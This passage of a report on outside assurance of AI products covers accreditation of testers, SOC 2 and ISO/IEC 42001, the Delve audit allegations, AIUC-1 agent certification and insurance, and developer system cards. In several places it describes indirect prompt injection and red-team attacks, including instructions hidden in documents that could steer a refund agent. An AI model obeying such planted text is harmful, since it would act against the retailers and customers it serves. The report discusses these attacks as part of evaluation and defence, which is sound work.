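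On 18 May 2026, Singapore announced a programme to accredit AI testers, according to the recap. At least five of the six firms named as interested had tested applications in the pilot. Accreditation could help buyers who can't judge a tester's competence, but an accredited firm can still run a narrow test if the client asks for one. New York City's law on hiring software provides no such accreditation for its bias auditors.

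Only three of the pilot's 17 applications used a language model to direct an agent. The 2026 group included an accounting application that uses agents and an agent for hiring. Checking intermediate steps is even more important for agents than it was for the medical summariser. An agent might pay a customer the right refund but open three other customers' records along the way, which a tester who checked only the payment would miss. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, an account by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources of a joint exercise with several other countries, makes the same point about checking how an agent reached its answer.

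To make this possible, the company has to log each step, including the instructions the agent received, the tools it used and the data it opened. Four of the pilot's applications couldn't provide enough of this detail. Adding it after launch can be expensive, so a compliance team should ask for it during product design.

Agents can also do the testing. Singapore's agencies and Google spent about four months trying out agents that operate a computer much as a person does. One agent checked government websites and found the dead pages and filler text that the team had planted. Another ran safety tests on chatbots in several languages, which greatly reduced the manual work, but it still made some errors, according to *AI Agents* (2026), a summary by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA). The most prominent security risk was indirect prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such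 as a web page, contains instructions that trick it into doing something else. A testing agent that reads a chatbot's answers could be vulnerable in the same way. Planting known faults, as the website team did, is a good way to check an automated tester before trusting it.

### Asking people how the system was built

The pilot deliberately left out how companies had built and managed their applications. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried out a method that examines this in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. An outside assessor interviews everyone from leaders to users, collects documents, data and code, and grades each stage of the system's life from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The grades cover both the process and its outcomes. For example, one row of the grading table covers whether the team considered how people already do the task, and the next covers whether the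 AI system improves on that. In the final report, the assessor can also conclude that they had too little access to judge the system, which is useful when a company withholds its data.

The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, tried the method on two real systems. They interviewed four people about a large company's tool for tagging business documents, and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They found problems that testing the outputs would not reveal. The document tool existed partly because the business was eager to show it was doing something with AI, despite scant evidence that the project was feasible. In one project, the team had not properly consulted the intended users, who received the system badly, and the organisation never deployed it. A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected the people it was meant to help, but had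 no way to find out.

The interviews were also limited because team members had left both projects, and some who remained struggled to remember early decisions. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend starting assurance while an organisation is still deciding whether to build the system, which is also when it would lose least by abandoning a bad idea.

The trial was small. The researchers collected no data on how well either system performed, so they tested only the half of their method that concerns process. They looked back at existing systems, one of which was no longer in use, and didn't follow either organisation to see whether it improved. They also interviewed six experts, whom they found through their professional contacts. The experts mostly thought the method was sound, but they judged it from a ten-minute presentation. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the university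 centre that helped to fund the work.

One expert, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better. Singapore found 17 organisations that agreed to it, but let them choose which risks to test and keep the scores private. A buyer or regulator who wants to set the scope and see the results will probably have to require both by contract or law.

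## What security reports and management certificates say about AI

A buyer who can't arrange an outside test of an AI product usually has to rely on documents the vendor already has. Two common ones are an accountant's SOC 2 report on the vendor's controls over security and related matters, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the vendor's management of AI. Some companies, including OpenAI, hold both, according to the unsigned reference site State of AI. These documents may not show how often the product gives a wrong answer.

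### How to read a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for SOC 2, and only a licensed accountant may sign a report. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explains in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that an examination provides as much assurance as an audit of financial statements. She stresses that SOC 2 is not a certification, because companies don't all undergo the same examination. An examination can cover up to five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, so two vendors with SOC 2 reports may have been examined on very different sets of categories.

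In a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A vendor could get a clean Type I report soon after writing its procedures, before anyone knew whether staff would follow them.

Suppose the retailer's refund chatbot comes from Tillbot, a fictional vendor with a Type II report.

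| Part of the report | What Tillbot's contains | What it means for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1 January to 30 June 2026 | The accountant tested nothing after June |
| Categories | Security only | The accountant did not examine whether answers are accurate |
| System | Tillbot's software and staff; leaves out the company that supplies the language model | The retailer needs that company's own report |
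| Opinion | Clean | The controls met the security criteria overall |
| Exceptions | 2 of 25 sampled software changes went live without a second person's approval | The chatbot's instructions may have changed without review |
| Customer's duties | Remove former employees' logins; keep uploaded policy pages up to date | Tillbot's controls work only if the retailer does its part |

The accountant's opinion appears near the front of the report, and the exceptions appear much later, beside the individual tests. The opinion can be clean despite exceptions if other controls make up for them. The retailer should still ask what the two unapproved changes were. Two failures in 25 is 8%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 26%. Even if a sample of 25 has no exceptions, the failure rate could be as high as 11%.

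Readers often skip the part of a security report that lists the customer's duties, which accountants call complementary user entity controls. Most of the refund chatbot's wrong answers came from an outdated policy page. If the retailer had uploaded that page, it would have been responsible for the failure, and Tillbot's report would have contained a warning about this.

The category closest to what the retailer wants to know is processing integrity, which covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. If Tillbot added this category, the accountant would probably look at how Tillbot tests its chatbot, but would judge that testing against Tillbot's own commitments to its customers. If Tillbot had promised only that every question would get a reply within five seconds, a clean opinion would be poor evidence that the chatbot states refund terms correctly.

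### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages the AI it develops, provides or uses. The organisation has to set a policy and objectives, assign responsibilities, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong.

Much of this depends on the risk assessment, in which the company identifies what could go wrong with its AI, estimates how likely and serious each problem is, and decides which ones to deal with. The company must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, so a problem that would do the company little harm can still require action.

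The company then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and its reasons. The company must compare these with the 38 controls in an annex to the standard and justify any it leaves out. Tillbot rents its language model, for example, so it might exclude some controls on training data. The statement is more informative than the certificate, which usually gives little more than the company's name, the dates and a sentence about scope. If that sentence covers only "internal use of AI tools", the certificate does not cover the chatbot Tillbot sells.

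Before issuing a certificate, an outside certifier reviews the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether staff follow the management system. The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit that covers only part of the system. It carries out a fuller audit before renewal. The certifier can suspend the certificate over a serious failure.

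The general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, prohibits them from selling advice on building management systems and from letting a client use their mark in a way that suggests they have certified a product. A vendor that advertises an "ISO 42001-certified chatbot" is therefore misusing its certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time they must spend on an audit. A national accreditation body can check that a certifier follows these rules, but accreditation is generally voluntary, and an unaccredited firm can sell a certificate that looks much the same as an accredited one.

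### A vendor with both documents and a chatbot that invents refund terms

Tillbot's risk assessment lists "wrong answers to customers" as a medium risk. To control it, staff put 200 questions to each new version of the chatbot and release it only if at least 95% of the answers are right. The certifier samples four releases and finds signed test reports for all of them, each showing about 192 correct answers. The certifier renews the certificate because the company has done what it said it would do.

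At that rate, the chatbot gets 4% of its answers wrong. If it answers 10,000 refund questions a month, it will misinform about 400 of the retailer's customers, more than twice the upper estimate in the earlier mitigation record. It will tell some of them about a 60-day refund period that has never existed. The certifier didn't miss anything, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate and Tillbot chose its own. The accountant didn't either, because invented refund terms don't breach the security of Tillbot's systems.

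Both documents are still useful. The SOC 2 report is decent evidence that strangers can't easily read customers' conversations, which the retailer could hardly test for itself. The certificate means Tillbot should have dated test reports with scores, so the retailer knows what to ask for.

### What the AICPA has said about AI

Accountants still examine vendors against criteria from 2017, which the AICPA left unchanged when it revised the accompanying guidance in 2022. According to *State of AI*, none of the criteria explicitly address AI. Accountants can still examine AI under the general criteria when it is part of the system or of how the vendor runs its controls, and KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* offers auditors and their clients training on when AI is relevant.

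In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new criteria for SOC 2 examinations, and it is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). If it adopts them, they will apply to examinations that begin on or after 31 December 2027. The most detailed account is *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) by Fitzgerald, who works for Secureframe, which sells software for SOC 2 preparation. The number of criteria would fall from 61 to 50. None would be specifically about AI, but the AICPA would add AI to the "points of focus", which are matters an accountant may consider when judging whether a company meets a criterion.

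The new points include AI governance, model monitoring, training data management, data poisoning (planting bad data to corrupt a model) and prompt manipulation. According to a count Fitzgerald cites, the guidance for 17 of the 50 criteria mentions AI. An accountant examining Tillbot's security in 2028 might therefore ask how Tillbot stops customers from tricking the chatbot and how it checks its language model supplier.

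The effect on accuracy would probably be smaller. The points about AI's inputs, processing and outputs belong to processing integrity, which Tillbot could still leave out. Accountants also don't have to address every point of focus, and the AICPA is still preparing guidance on how to use the criteria for AI, according to Fitzgerald. Accountants will have to wait for that guidance to learn how many test questions are enough or what error rate is too high, and it may not include those answers.

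The AICPA has also proposed changes to how companies describe their systems in SOC 2 reports (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). The changes would help buyers if they required vendors to disclose where they use AI and whose models they rent.

The AICPA has moved faster in other areas. In October it published advice on AI for auditors of financial statements (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). That month it also announced a partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the firm behind the AIUC-1 standard, on a separate certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

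### The allegations against Delve

Even a buyer who reads a SOC 2 report carefully assumes that an accountant did the work it describes. In March 2026 an anonymous author challenged that assumption in the case of Delve, a startup whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other checks. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, put Delve's valuation at $300 million.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) accuses the company Delve of supplying fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. DeepDelver, who works for a company that used Delve, describes accepting ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place. The allegations also cover ISO 27001, the information-security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001.

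Much of the evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' draft audit reports. In an email that DeepDelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, acknowledged to clients that human error had made the document public. He called the accusations about the audits false and assured clients that their reports were valid.

The most widely quoted figure is that 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports shared the same text. DeepDelver searched the reports for a sentence about software that scans employees' devices, and got almost the same result for two other sentences. This is weaker evidence of fraud than it sounds, because the sentence about scanning comes from the system description, which the audited company is supposed to provide. Companies that use the same software may well start from the same template. The template may have been inaccurate for many of them, but that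 would not show that the accountant skipped the tests.

The accountants' results are harder to explain. According to all 259 Type II reports, the accountant could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left during the period. If each company independently had a 2% chance of losing a customer in those three months, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be 0.98²⁵⁹, or about 0.5%. For most businesses 2% is far too low, so the true chance is much smaller. In all 259 reports, the result given for a control about cyber insurance was also a conclusion about security incidents, with the same word missing from the sentence. An accountant who had checked the insurance would presumably have mentioned the policy.

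DeepDelver also reports seeing drafts that already contained test results and the accountant's opinion, although the client had not yet described its business or signed anything. If that is accurate, somebody wrote the conclusions before knowing what the company did. An accountant could still have done the tests later and rewritten the drafts. The accountants' working papers would show whether that happened, but firms normally keep those confidential.

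According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve denied the allegations and said that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that its supposedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. Templates could explain the shared descriptions but not the identical test results. If the auditors were as independent as Delve maintains, they would have to explain those results.

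DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months used one of two audit firms, and that these firms signed the reports without a real examination. Delve replied that clients can choose their own auditor and that other companies widely use the firms in its network. A firm could support Delve's account by showing a professional reviewer the tests it designed and the evidence it collected for a few of these clients.

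### What followed

Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Delve, parted ways with the company, according to Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Lovable, an AI company that Delve had advertised as a customer, announced that it had already switched to another provider in late 2025 (bsykes, *The Delve Scandal*). These business decisions don't establish whether the allegations are true.

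The AICPA responded to the practice without naming Delve. In May it alerted peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, to SOC 2 examinations with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that a firm fails to meet professional standards if it doesn't design its examination around the client's own risks. Reviewers who see warning signs may now compare several examinations, often about five, because a single file often doesn't reveal the problem. The guidance is not a finding against Delve or its auditors.

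In February, before the allegations became widely known, members of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group warned about software vendors that promised reports within weeks or even hours and sent the work to networks of accounting firms (the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*). One member said some firms' reports were identical except for the client's logo. Several of these members work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, so they have an interest in persuading buyers that good examinations cost more. But their concern about incentives is reasonable. An accounting firm that gets most of its clients from one software vendor risks losing them if it fails too many, and clients have little reason to complain about an easy pass.

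Buyers have the best reason to object to identical wording, but they usually see only one report, so they can't detect repetition that is obvious across 259. A large company with reports from dozens of suppliers could compare them with ordinary text-matching software. It should focus on the test results, since shared descriptions may have an innocent explanation.

### Checking the report and the auditor

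Before relying on a report, a buyer should confirm that the accounting firm is licensed and look for its latest peer review. The AICPA requires peer reviewers to include SOC 2 work if the firm does any, and the reviewers examine working papers that the buyer will never see. IANS suggests asking whether the firm has a business relationship with the vendor's compliance software provider, when it gets access to the evidence, and how many clients it audits a year. The number of clients matters because three accountants signing 1,000 reports a year would have less than one working day of accountant time for each report.

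Price can be informative too. DeepDelver reports that Delve cut its offer from $15,000 to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. According to DeepDelver, the customer never got the test because Delve said an automated scan would be enough.

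A buyer shown an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should check that the certifier is accredited for that standard and that the certificate's scope includes the product. The buyer should also ask for the statement of applicability and the date and findings of the last surveillance audit. The vendor may refuse to share the full audit report, but it should be able to describe any serious failures and how it dealt with them.

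Many buyers also send vendors a questionnaire about security and AI. The answers are only as reliable as the vendor. DeepDelver describes a case in which an AI tool filled in about 70% of one customer's questionnaire from the company's written policies. The answers included claims about security measures that the company had never put in place. Comparing the answers with the policies would not have exposed the false claims, because the two matched.

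Some of the company's prospective customers accepted its SOC 2 report without reading it. Others asked for the penetration test report and the latest risk assessment, which it could not honestly provide, and it lost several deals. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that customers can expose problems a report conceals by asking for specific evidence, ideally evidence that a vendor can easily provide if it has done the work.

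The retailer might ask Tillbot for its last three test reports, including the questions, the version tested and the wrong answers, and for a record of how it mitigated one serious failure. The retailer might also pick five controls from the SOC 2 report and ask to see the evidence for them on a video call. If Tillbot claims that a second person approves every software change, it should be able to show who approved a change made on a date the retailer chooses.

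### What the checking costs

Vendors share one report with all their customers because a separate audit for each would be expensive. If Tillbot has 500 customers and each sends an auditor for two days a year, Tillbot's staff will have to deal with 1,000 days of audits annually. Most of the auditors will ask the same questions, and giving them all access to Tillbot's systems would be a security risk. A single good examination is much cheaper than 500 separate ones and probably more thorough than most customers could manage.

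Buyers also have limited time. Suppose the retailer has 200 suppliers with SOC 2 reports, and reading each one properly and checking its auditor takes three hours. That is 600 hours, or about 16 weeks' work for one person, so the retailer can't investigate every supplier in depth.

The retailer could instead ask a random 20 of the 200 suppliers for the evidence underlying their reports. If ten of the 200 reports were fabricated and the check always exposed a fabricated one, the retailer would have about a 66% chance of catching at least one. But any particular bad supplier would have only a one in ten chance of being caught, so a random check is better at discouraging fraud than at protecting the retailer from a supplier it depends on. The retailer should therefore always check suppliers that hold sensitive data or deal directly with its customers, and randomly sample the rest.

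Testing an AI product's answers is often cheaper than auditing its security, because the buyer needs no access to the vendor's systems. The retailer could write 300 refund questions, put them to the chatbot and mark the answers in perhaps four days. Even a 50-question test, which would take an afternoon, would have a 92% chance of turning up at least one wrong answer if the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time.

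## A certificate for AI agents that is tied to insurance

A retailer can test a refund chatbot by asking it questions. If an AI agent can also issue the refunds, the retailer has to check what it did in the payment system as well as what it told the customer. SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates don't measure how well a particular agent behaves.

In 2025 a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that is tied to insurance. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company raised $15 million to offer a standard, audits and insurance together. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, compares this to car insurance, where a driver may pay less for a car with airbags. Vendors whose agents pass the audit could get better insurance terms, which would give them a financial reason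 to make their agents safer.

### What AIUC-1 requires

According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six areas. They break down into 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional, depending on what the agent does.

| Area | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | Have outsiders attack the agent, for example with prompt injection |
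| Safety | Test for harmful or biased answers before launch |
| Reliability | Guard against invented statements and unsafe use of connected tools |
| Accountability | Log the agent's activity and plan for its failures |
| Society | Keep people from using the agent for cyberattacks or catastrophic harm |

The optional controls can matter a great deal. AIUC's 2026 *Response to Consultation* advises the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The controls restrict which payment tools the agent can use, limit its transactions and record each use. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control that applies only if somebody selects it, so two certified refund agents could differ in whether a person ever approves a large payment.

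Vendors provide three kinds of evidence: the results of hostile tests, technical safeguards that a reviewer can check in the code, and written policies (Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*). Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that every requirement needs a policy, a technical safeguard, a working process and quarterly red teaming. This seems to overstate what the certificate requires, because CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement to document a plan for hallucinations that cost customers a lot of money, which a vendor could presumably meet with a written plan alone.

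Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. According to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), AIUC first compares the agent with the standard and helps the vendor fix any gaps. AIUC then attacks the agent in its live environment, and an audit firm examines the evidence. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

AIUC may also revise the standard every quarter, which helps the standard keep up with new attacks. But two certificates issued nine months apart may be based on different tests, so a buyer should ask which version of the standard applied. Because the tests are quarterly, a faulty update released the day after one may go untested for three months.

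### From a rule about hallucinations to a test report

Under requirement D002, vendors of agents that generate text or speech must have outside experts test for hallucinations at least every three months. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, which reproduces the requirement, the testers' report must cover the risks tested, the method, the findings and the progress of any fixes.

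Suppose Tillbot, the fictional chatbot vendor, applies for a certificate for an agent that answers questions about refunds and pays refunds. AIUC bases its tests partly on real incidents, and Kvist gives the example of Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy. So the testers might hold 400 conversations with Tillbot's agent, including some where the customer asks about a refund rule that doesn't exist. The agent gives wrong terms in 48 of the 400 conversations, or 12%. Tillbot then adds a groundedness filter, which blocks statements that the retailer's documents don't support. In 400 new conversations, the agent gives wrong terms in six, or 1.5%.

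A useful report would describe those six errors. For example, five might misstate a deadline by a day, and the sixth might promise a refund on a £2,000 sofa that the customer has already damaged. The report would also give the range for the true error rate, roughly 0.6% to 3.2%.

D002 doesn't specify the number of conversations or a maximum error rate. Its wording would allow Tillbot to test 50 conversations instead of 400, or to report the 12% along with a plan to reduce it. Kvist says that much of the standard is about disclosure because a hospital and a retailer will accept different risks. That is reasonable for a standard that covers many industries, but it means buyers have to read the report.

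AIUC recommends fuller evidence in its advice to the Financial Stability Board. For important or high-risk uses, it suggests records that include acceptance criteria, the severity of each finding, retests and residual risk. It also says that the institution using the agent, not the assessor, should decide whether the risk is acceptable.

### What the certified companies published

| Company | What it had certified | Published number of tests | Published failure rate or severity |
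|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Platform for voice agents | 5,835, in 14 risk categories | None |
| UiPath | Office automation software, with three products tested | More than 2,000 | None |
| KPMG | aIQ Capture, an agent-based system for its own business | More than 900 | None |

ElevenLabs announced that the tests confirmed its agents' "robustness for enterprise deployment", and an insurance policy followed. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* adds that the audit firm Schellman, which had also audited UiPath for ISO/IEC 42001, examined the company's policies and safeguards. KPMG (2026) tested for hallucinations, prompt injection and unsafe content, among other things. More companies have since been certified. Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that BlackLine, a finance software company, was certified in November.

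Certification produces the missing pass and fail rates for each category of risk, and the company receives a full breakdown, according to Limebear, who works for ElevenLabs. Zeno.FM says the audit report is 100 pages long and claims that it replaces about 70% of the usual exchanges over vendor questionnaires. Prospective customers can ask for the report.

The best public indication of failure rates comes from *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview with Kvist and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host had invested in AIUC. Kvist said that some kinds of attack succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round of tests, and that the rate often falls by 90% after the vendor adds safeguards. An agent that started at 25% would then still fail against one attack in 40. These figures are selected examples, not averages, and Kvist didn't say whether the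 later rounds used new attacks.

The host pointed out that safeguards against known attacks may not stop new ones. He cited research in which human attackers who could adapt got past essentially every defence, and asked how AIUC knows when to stop testing. Kvist replied that there was no neat answer and that the decision meant weighing cost and effort against confidence.

### Why the number of tests says little

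ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests average about 417 per category. If an agent passed all 417 tests in a category, and the tests were independent and realistic, the rule of three would put its true failure rate below about 0.7%. But the published test count would be the same if the agent had failed 146 of the 5,835 tests, or 2.5%.

The choice of tests can matter more than the number. Suppose an agent fails 100 of 1,000 difficult tests, or 10%. If the testers add 4,000 easy tests and the agent passes them all, its failure rate drops to 2% although the agent hasn't changed. The severity of the failures matters too. An agent that was curt with customers in 100 tests would have a worse pass rate than one that sent five customers' bank details to strangers, but most companies would prefer the curt agent.

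A buyer also has to check which agent the testers used, because a company can't treat ElevenLabs's certificate as its own just because it built its agent on the platform. ElevenLabs says that customers have deployed more than three million voice agents there, each of which may have its own instructions, documents and connected tools. It also says that an agent built on the platform starts up to 75% of the way towards certification, and customers have to complete the rest. One customer, the Italian property site Immobiliare.it, certified its own agent in four weeks.

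### What the insurance covers

The ElevenLabs policy dates from February 2026. It covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, and established insurers back it, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Stan reports that the insurance available with AIUC-1 comes through Lloyd's of London, a market where insurers share large or unusual risks.

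Customers using a certified agent may not have insurance against the failures the standard is meant to prevent, although Stan writes that they do. UiPath's and KPMG's announcements don't mention a policy, and Kvist describes insurance as a separate yearly purchase that many certified companies also want.

Who gets paid depends on the details of the policy. Suppose Tillbot's agent wrongly pays 300 refunds of £80, which costs the retailer £24,000. If the policy has a £25,000 deductible, the insurer pays nothing. If the policy covers only legal claims against Tillbot, the retailer may have to make a claim against Tillbot first. If the agent had the right terms but took the wrong action, the insurer might argue that the error wasn't a hallucination. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't give the policy's limit, deductible, price or exclusions.

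Dattani suggests avoiding some of these arguments with parametric cover, in which the insurer pays an agreed sum when a defined event occurs. The retailer would get its money faster, though the sum might be more or less than it lost.

### How to price failures with little history

To set a price, an insurer estimates how often a loss will happen and how much it will cost, then adds expenses, profit and a margin for error. Car insurers can base these estimates on millions of past accidents. For AI agents, Dattani proposes using red-team results instead, since insurers already know what a data leak or a lawsuit tends to cost.

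This solves only part of the problem. Suppose an agent handles a million conversations a year, one in 10,000 of them is an attempt to extract another customer's data, and 2.5% of attempts succeed. At £20,000 a leak, the expected cost is 100 × 0.025 × £20,000, or £50,000 a year. If one in 1,000 is an attempt, the expected cost is £500,000 a year. The tests provide only the 2.5% success rate, which will be wrong if real attackers use different methods from the testers.

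Insurers would eventually learn the true cost from claims, but there are few so far. Dattani says that large companies are having losses of around a million dollars and smaller ones of thousands or tens of thousands. He says many absorb these losses themselves, so insurers never find out. An insurer that has received ten claims in a year can conclude only that the underlying yearly average is probably between 5 and 18. By the time it has more data, vendors may have replaced the models that caused those claims.

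Shared failures are a bigger danger. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay an average of $10 million a year, and its payouts will exceed $20 million less than once every 500 years. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update causes a $1 million loss at all of them. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year with a faulty update. It would need to hold far more capital and charge higher premiums to cover the cost of doing so.

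AIUC acknowledges this risk and recommends monitoring how many institutions rely on the same model or agent platform. Kvist also favours capping what insurers pay, as the US does for nuclear power, where the government takes over paying for losses above a limit. Businesses that use AI agents have no such protection, so they would bear any losses above the cap themselves.

### Why companies may need separate cover

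Most older business policies didn't mention AI, so insurers and policyholders were unsure whether the policies covered harm caused by AI. In January 2026 the analytics company Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes widely used policy wording, released standard clauses that insurers can add to exclude certain losses from generative AI. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that the broker Gallagher has started to see the exclusions in general liability policies, which cover a business against claims from the public.

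This gives companies a reason to buy separate cover. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes specialist insurers and startups starting to cover the risks that other policies exclude. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC but did the research before joining. Recamara (2026), in *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*, reports that the insurer CFC has also added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy.

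The new policies may not cover what the exclusions remove, however. One of the Verisk clauses excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury, which includes libel, while the ElevenLabs policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and leaks. If a retailer's agent gives a customer dangerous instructions for a heater and the customer is burned, the retailer's general policy might not pay because of the exclusion, and a policy limited to financial losses might not pay either. If the agent misstates refund terms, the general policy probably never covered the loss, since such policies don't normally pay for purely financial harm. A compliance team should compare the exclusions in its existing policies with the new cover, line by line.

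### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser calls the resulting incentives the most consequential question about AIUC-1. He cites Zack Korman's argument that the arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares it to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave many risky investments high grades before the 2008 financial crisis.

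AIUC also helps vendors close gaps before it tests them, a combination that the rules for certifiers of management systems forbid. Some vendors help shape the standard. ElevenLabs contributes to the requirements for voice agents, and UiPath was a founding technical contributor. Their engineers probably know more than anyone about how such agents fail, but they have an interest in requirements their products can meet.

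The vendor decides which agent to submit. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", and that the vendor also has discretion over the agent's tools and data. AIUC has since proposed a definition for the Financial Stability Board's glossary, but even a good definition wouldn't stop a vendor from submitting its safest product. Sigman, who works for Schellman, says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, but buyers could rely on this only if the standard required it.

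The vendor also picks the auditor. AIUC accredited Schellman first, and BSI (in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*) and Sensiba now advertise the service too. Competition for clients could encourage lenient audits, as accountants fear it has with SOC 2, and the allegations against Delve suggest that buyers might not notice. But AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so a lenient auditor could mainly weaken the review of policies and safeguards.

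The AICPA's partnership with AIUC combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1 in one offering, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Accountants answer to professional standards and peer reviewers, so their involvement may bring some outside scrutiny, but that scrutiny wouldn't by itself remove the conflict between testing agents and selling insurance for them.

### Whether insurance losses would keep AIUC honest

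AIUC's founders reply that, unlike the rating agencies, they will lose money if they certify bad agents. Dattani said in the interview that insurers would pay AIUC according to the profit on the policies, so large losses would reduce or eliminate its income. Kvist said that insurers would also stop working with AIUC after heavy losses, which would put it out of business.

This incentive is real but weaker than bearing the losses directly. The insurers pay the claims, while AIUC risks its share of the profit and its reputation. Vendors pay for certification separately, and Kvist broadly confirmed that the price runs from five figures to six. Suppose a certifier charges a vendor $60,000 a year and would earn another $10,000 from the vendor's insurance policy if there were few claims. Rejecting the vendor could cost the certifier $70,000 a year, while approving a weak agent puts only the $10,000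 at immediate risk. The insurers might eventually drop a careless certifier, but probably not over one bad agent among a hundred good ones.

The incentive also depends on the vendor buying insurance. If the vendor of a certified agent has no policy, AIUC loses only reputation when the agent fails. Even with a policy, somebody else bears any harm that the policy excludes or that exceeds its limit. This matters most for the "society" requirements, because the victims of a cyberattack that uses a certified agent may have no connection to the vendor or its customers.

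Claims data could show whether certification works, but none appeared to have been published by early December 2026. The first policy is less than a year old, so AIUC itself may not have enough data to tell. If 2% of uncertified agents and 1% of certified ones led to a claim each year, researchers would need about 2,300 policies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to allow for the likelihood that careful vendors are more willing to seek certification.

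AIUC could publish other evidence much sooner. For each risk category, it could give the failure rates of all its certified agents in the first round, the last round and the next quarterly test, without naming vendors. Buyers could then see how much the agents improved and whether the improvement lasted.

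## What outside reviewers can establish about AI developers' safety claims

Tillbot's refund agent, like most corporate AI products, runs on a language model that another company trained. Tillbot can change the agent's instructions and filters, but neither Tillbot nor AIUC can see how the developer trained the model or which faults appeared during training. A few developers supply most of the models, so vendors and their customers depend on what those developers publish about their own testing and on how much of it outsiders can check.

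### What developers publish

| Document | What it covers | What a deployer's risk team can use | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Tests of one model, or a few related ones, at release | Known weaknesses, failure rates, the exact version tested | The deployer's own tools, documents and customers |
| Risk report | The developer's argument about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe | Past incidents and gaps in safeguards | Most everyday errors |
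| Safety framework | The developer's policy on which dangers to test for and what to do about them | Commitments to ask about, and changes to them | Evidence that the developer kept them |

The retailer would get the most use from the system card. Suppose the card for Tillbot's model reports that 2% of attacks using instructions hidden in a document succeeded. Tillbot can add the same kind of attack to its own tests, and the retailer can ask what would prevent a refund if the agent followed the hidden instructions. The 2% rate won't apply to Tillbot, because the developer measured it without Tillbot's tools and filters.

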